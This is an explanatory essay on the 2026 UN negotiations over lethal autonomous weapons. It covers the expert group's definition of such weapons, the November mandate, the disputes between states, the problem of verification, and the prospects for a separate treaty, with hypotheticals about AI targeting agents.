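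The Convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. Any deal is therefore likely to reflect the lowest common denominator, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have used the rule to block negotiations. However, the rule also keeps these countries in the talks, because they would have less reason to attend if others could outvote them. A protocol they rejected would not bind them.

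A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, does the detailed work. From 2024 to 2026 it met for 30 days under Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador. Its task was to agree on "elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The term is deliberately vague and can mean a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

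Most supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict all others, for instance with the ICRC's limits on targets, area and time. Their proposals differ in detail. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). His wording does not single out weapons that target people.

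The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives several reasons for banning these weapons. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which they would not seriously endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. Police might also start using them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and armed groups could acquire or modify them.

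The proposed ban would let a weapon select and destroy a tank on its own, with the crew inside, but not a soldier walking beside it. The best argument for this odd distinction is that a tank is almost always a military object, while a person who looks like a fighter may be a farmer with a rifle or a soldier trying to surrender. Armies could still attack the soldier with a remotely piloted drone.

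### What the experts agreed on in September

The group formally adopted its non-binding final report on 4 September 2026, although the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished in the early hours of the next day.

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system was in dispute until the end. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology that can identify a target, select it and attack it with no operator stepping in during those tasks. UNODA lists further suggestions from the chair about the definition, dated 31 August, the first day of the final session.

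Before the adoption, In den Bosch explained for the record how to read the final version. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so whether a system meets it depends on what the system can do. The group had not adopted proposals to define systems by their purpose or primary function.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a class of targets and it decides which objects to attack, the system meets the definition. The Pentagon's directive also distinguishes a particular group from a general class. But the directive exempts a weapon from senior review if nobody intends to use it autonomously, whereas on the chair's reading the weapon would count as autonomous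 if it could attack that way. It is less clear whether a weapon is "capable" of something it could do only after a software update.

A week later, In den Bosch told the parties that the report requires both **human judgement and control**, to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. His presentation is in the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States had sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording on judgement and control creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It also considers autonomous functions acceptable within mission parameters a person has authorised beforehand.

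The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. One paragraph of the July draft prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The adopted report still restricts systems that cannot comply with that law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The ICRC asked for a ban on weapons that target people and a provision allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature. The July draft did not include the ban, and negotiators had already removed the provision. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

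The remaining measures include legal reviews, steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. They are based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapon is used and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The final version also dropped references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law.

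Losing the word "reliability" may matter most for AI agents. A rule that requires adequate reliability lets a reviewer ask for a measured failure rate. A state that has not counted a weapon's errors could more easily claim to understand the weapon's effects than claim that the weapon is reliable.

### Two agents under the September text

Suppose a commander orders an AI agent to destroy the enemy armour in a valley. A scout drone finds eight vehicles, and the agent chooses six of them and sends an armed drone at each. The armed drones do not choose their targets, and the agent has no warhead, so a rule applied to each separately could miss both. The December draft avoids this problem by defining an autonomous weapon system as a *combination* of weapons and other components, so the agent and its drones are one system.

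It is less clear whether the commander has exercised enough control. Under Türkiye's reading, authorising the valley, the type of target and the time in advance might be enough. Campaigners who want a fresh human decision for each attack would disagree. If the text becomes a treaty without further detail, armies could follow either interpretation.

Suppose a second agent only recommends targets, and an officer approves or rejects each one. If the agent runs on a computer at headquarters with no connection to any weapon, it falls outside the definition. The definition would also exclude Lavender, however briefly officers checked its proposals.

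If an AI agent can send orders to armed drones and only a software setting makes it wait for approval, the agent and drones together would arguably be an autonomous weapon, even while an officer approves every strike. This is because the classification depends on what a system can do, and with the setting off, the agent and drones could select and attack targets by themselves.

| What the agent can do | Does the definition cover it? |
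|---|---|
| Choose vehicles in a valley and send drones to attack them | Yes |
| Only divide vehicles that an officer has marked among the drones | Probably not |
| Recommend targets, and order strikes itself if someone changes a setting | Probably |
| Recommend targets without any link to a weapon | No |

The third row would be controversial because it covers systems that the Pentagon treats as semi-autonomous. It would also give developers a reason to enforce human approval with a separate lock that the agent cannot change, since the system would then no longer be capable of attacking without that approval.

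In principle, existing law still protects people from a bad recommendation. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify a target concerns the specific person or object under attack. If a person selects the target in advance, the attacker can finish verifying it before launching the weapon. An officer who approves the second agent's proposal therefore has an opportunity to verify the target, but the September text does not ensure that the officer has enough time to do so.

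### The Review Conference in November

The parties met from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, then recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. Under its earlier mandate, the group was to develop only elements of an instrument, so this is some progress, but countries that oppose a binding treaty can still block one in 2028.

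Much of the dispute was about the verb "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thoeni, said some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. That article, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, gives the replacement as "develop", while AP gives it as "elaborate". The difference may only be one of translation.

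About 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The Ukrainian site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Ukraine supported or was willing to accept a protocol.

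The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it fell short of Guterres' goal of a binding treaty by the end of the year. She stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate". All three assessments are compatible, because states agreed for the first time to draft an instrument on these weapons, but the agreement does not require any army to change anything until at least 2028.

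### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States argue that existing law governs autonomous weapons, and they prefer national guidelines to new binding rules. Russia told the parties in September that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. It considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

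They are right that no attack with an autonomous weapon is exempt from the law. General rules also adapt well to new technology, while a detailed treaty could ban a weapon that later turns out to spare civilians. But the law does not specify how long a weapon may search after a person has assessed an area, or whether one authorisation can cover 20 attacks. If each state answers these questions for itself, armies may disagree about whether the same use of a weapon is lawful. Austria warned of such a "myriad of national approaches".

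In den Bosch also said in a March interview with Reuters, republished by bdnews24 (2026), that some states see gaps in accountability because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. A treaty could help by requiring each army to name the person responsible for an autonomous weapon's mission and its limits.

The Convention is evidence that general rules are not always enough. When states agreed on specific rules for mines, humanitarian law already required soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants. States also banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. These precedents show that states have often found specific rules useful, though they do not prove that autonomous weapons need a protocol.

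China takes a middle position. It supports a ban in principle, but apparently only on weapons that meet all five of its conditions. The condition about learning beyond human expectations makes sense, because such a weapon may no longer behave as it did when lawyers reviewed it. But a definition this narrow lets China support a treaty without giving up much. In September it welcomed the experts' report and called for a mandate that everyone could accept.

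The number of states in favour depends on what they are asked to support. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to the ICRC's statement after the conference, quoted by A News. The vote took place in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 states that want a legally binding instrument. In September, 76 had said they were ready to move to negotiations. A state can vote for "an instrument" and still prefer a non-binding declaration, so the 163 states would not necessarily all join a treaty.

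### Whether anyone could check compliance

A government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have done the same. Inspectors can count missiles, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be identical except for their software, which soldiers could replace minutes after an inspection. Governments are also reluctant to reveal their software. Türkiye said in September that nobody should read the experts' report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

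Investigators could sometimes find evidence after an attack. Suppose drones destroy 12 trucks in an area where jamming has blocked all radio links for an hour, and the wreckage contains no fibre-optic cable. Nobody can have been steering the drones at the end, but pilots may have chosen the trucks before the links failed and let terminal guidance steer the drones from there. To rule this out, investigators would need the attacker's mission records, which the attacker has strong reason to withhold.

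A treaty could require states to deposit a *digital fingerprint* of each weapon's software with a neutral body. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the program, and in practice any change to the program produces a different one. After a disputed attack, the state would hand over the program, and investigators would check whether it matched the fingerprint. A match would show that the state had not altered the program since depositing the fingerprint, but not that the drones used in the attack had been running it.

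Some rules are easier to check than others. Inspectors can see that a drone carries one warhead, and they could watch a test to see whether a weapon ignores dummies that look like people. But they could hardly confirm that commanders assess an area properly before each mission.

Poor verification is a serious objection to a treaty, but not a decisive one. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and nobody verifies in advance that armies will distinguish civilians from combatants, as the law requires. Such rules work mainly through training, legal advice and the prospect of punishment. They are more likely to hold where cheating brings little advantage. If its enemy cheats, an army that has agreed only to keep munitions from searching towns for targets loses less than one that has given up all autonomous weapons.

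### A treaty without the major military powers

Supporters who do not want to wait until 2028 have two other routes. One is through the Convention itself, which lets any party propose a protocol. If a majority of at least 65 agrees, the UN Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots explains. Seventy of the 76 states that were ready to negotiate in September are parties, so supporters seem to have the votes, but those 70 did not promise to bypass the consensus rule. The Convention also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as they adopted the Convention, so opponents could attend the conference and claim a veto there too.

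The other route is a separate treaty, which states could negotiate through the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, or at a conference of their own. Russia calls a move to another forum counterproductive. But states adopted separate treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the Convention had produced less than many of them wanted. If they didn't have to satisfy every military power, states could ban weapons that target people and restore the requirements on reliability.

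A weakness of a separate treaty is that the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out. It could still influence them, depending on who signs, because their allies may refuse to buy, host or operate a banned weapon. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members said in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. If they also joined a separate treaty, American forces in Europe would have to take it into account. But their statement was about talks inside the Convention, where the United States has a veto.

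The mine ban also shows how such a treaty can weaken. Russia never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. Countries with the same fear might hesitate to give up autonomous weapons that Russia is free to build.

Supporters of strict rules lose little by preparing a separate treaty while the experts continue to meet in Geneva. The new mandate does not penalize opponents for stalling, and one of their few reasons to compromise is the prospect that other states will write strict rules without them.
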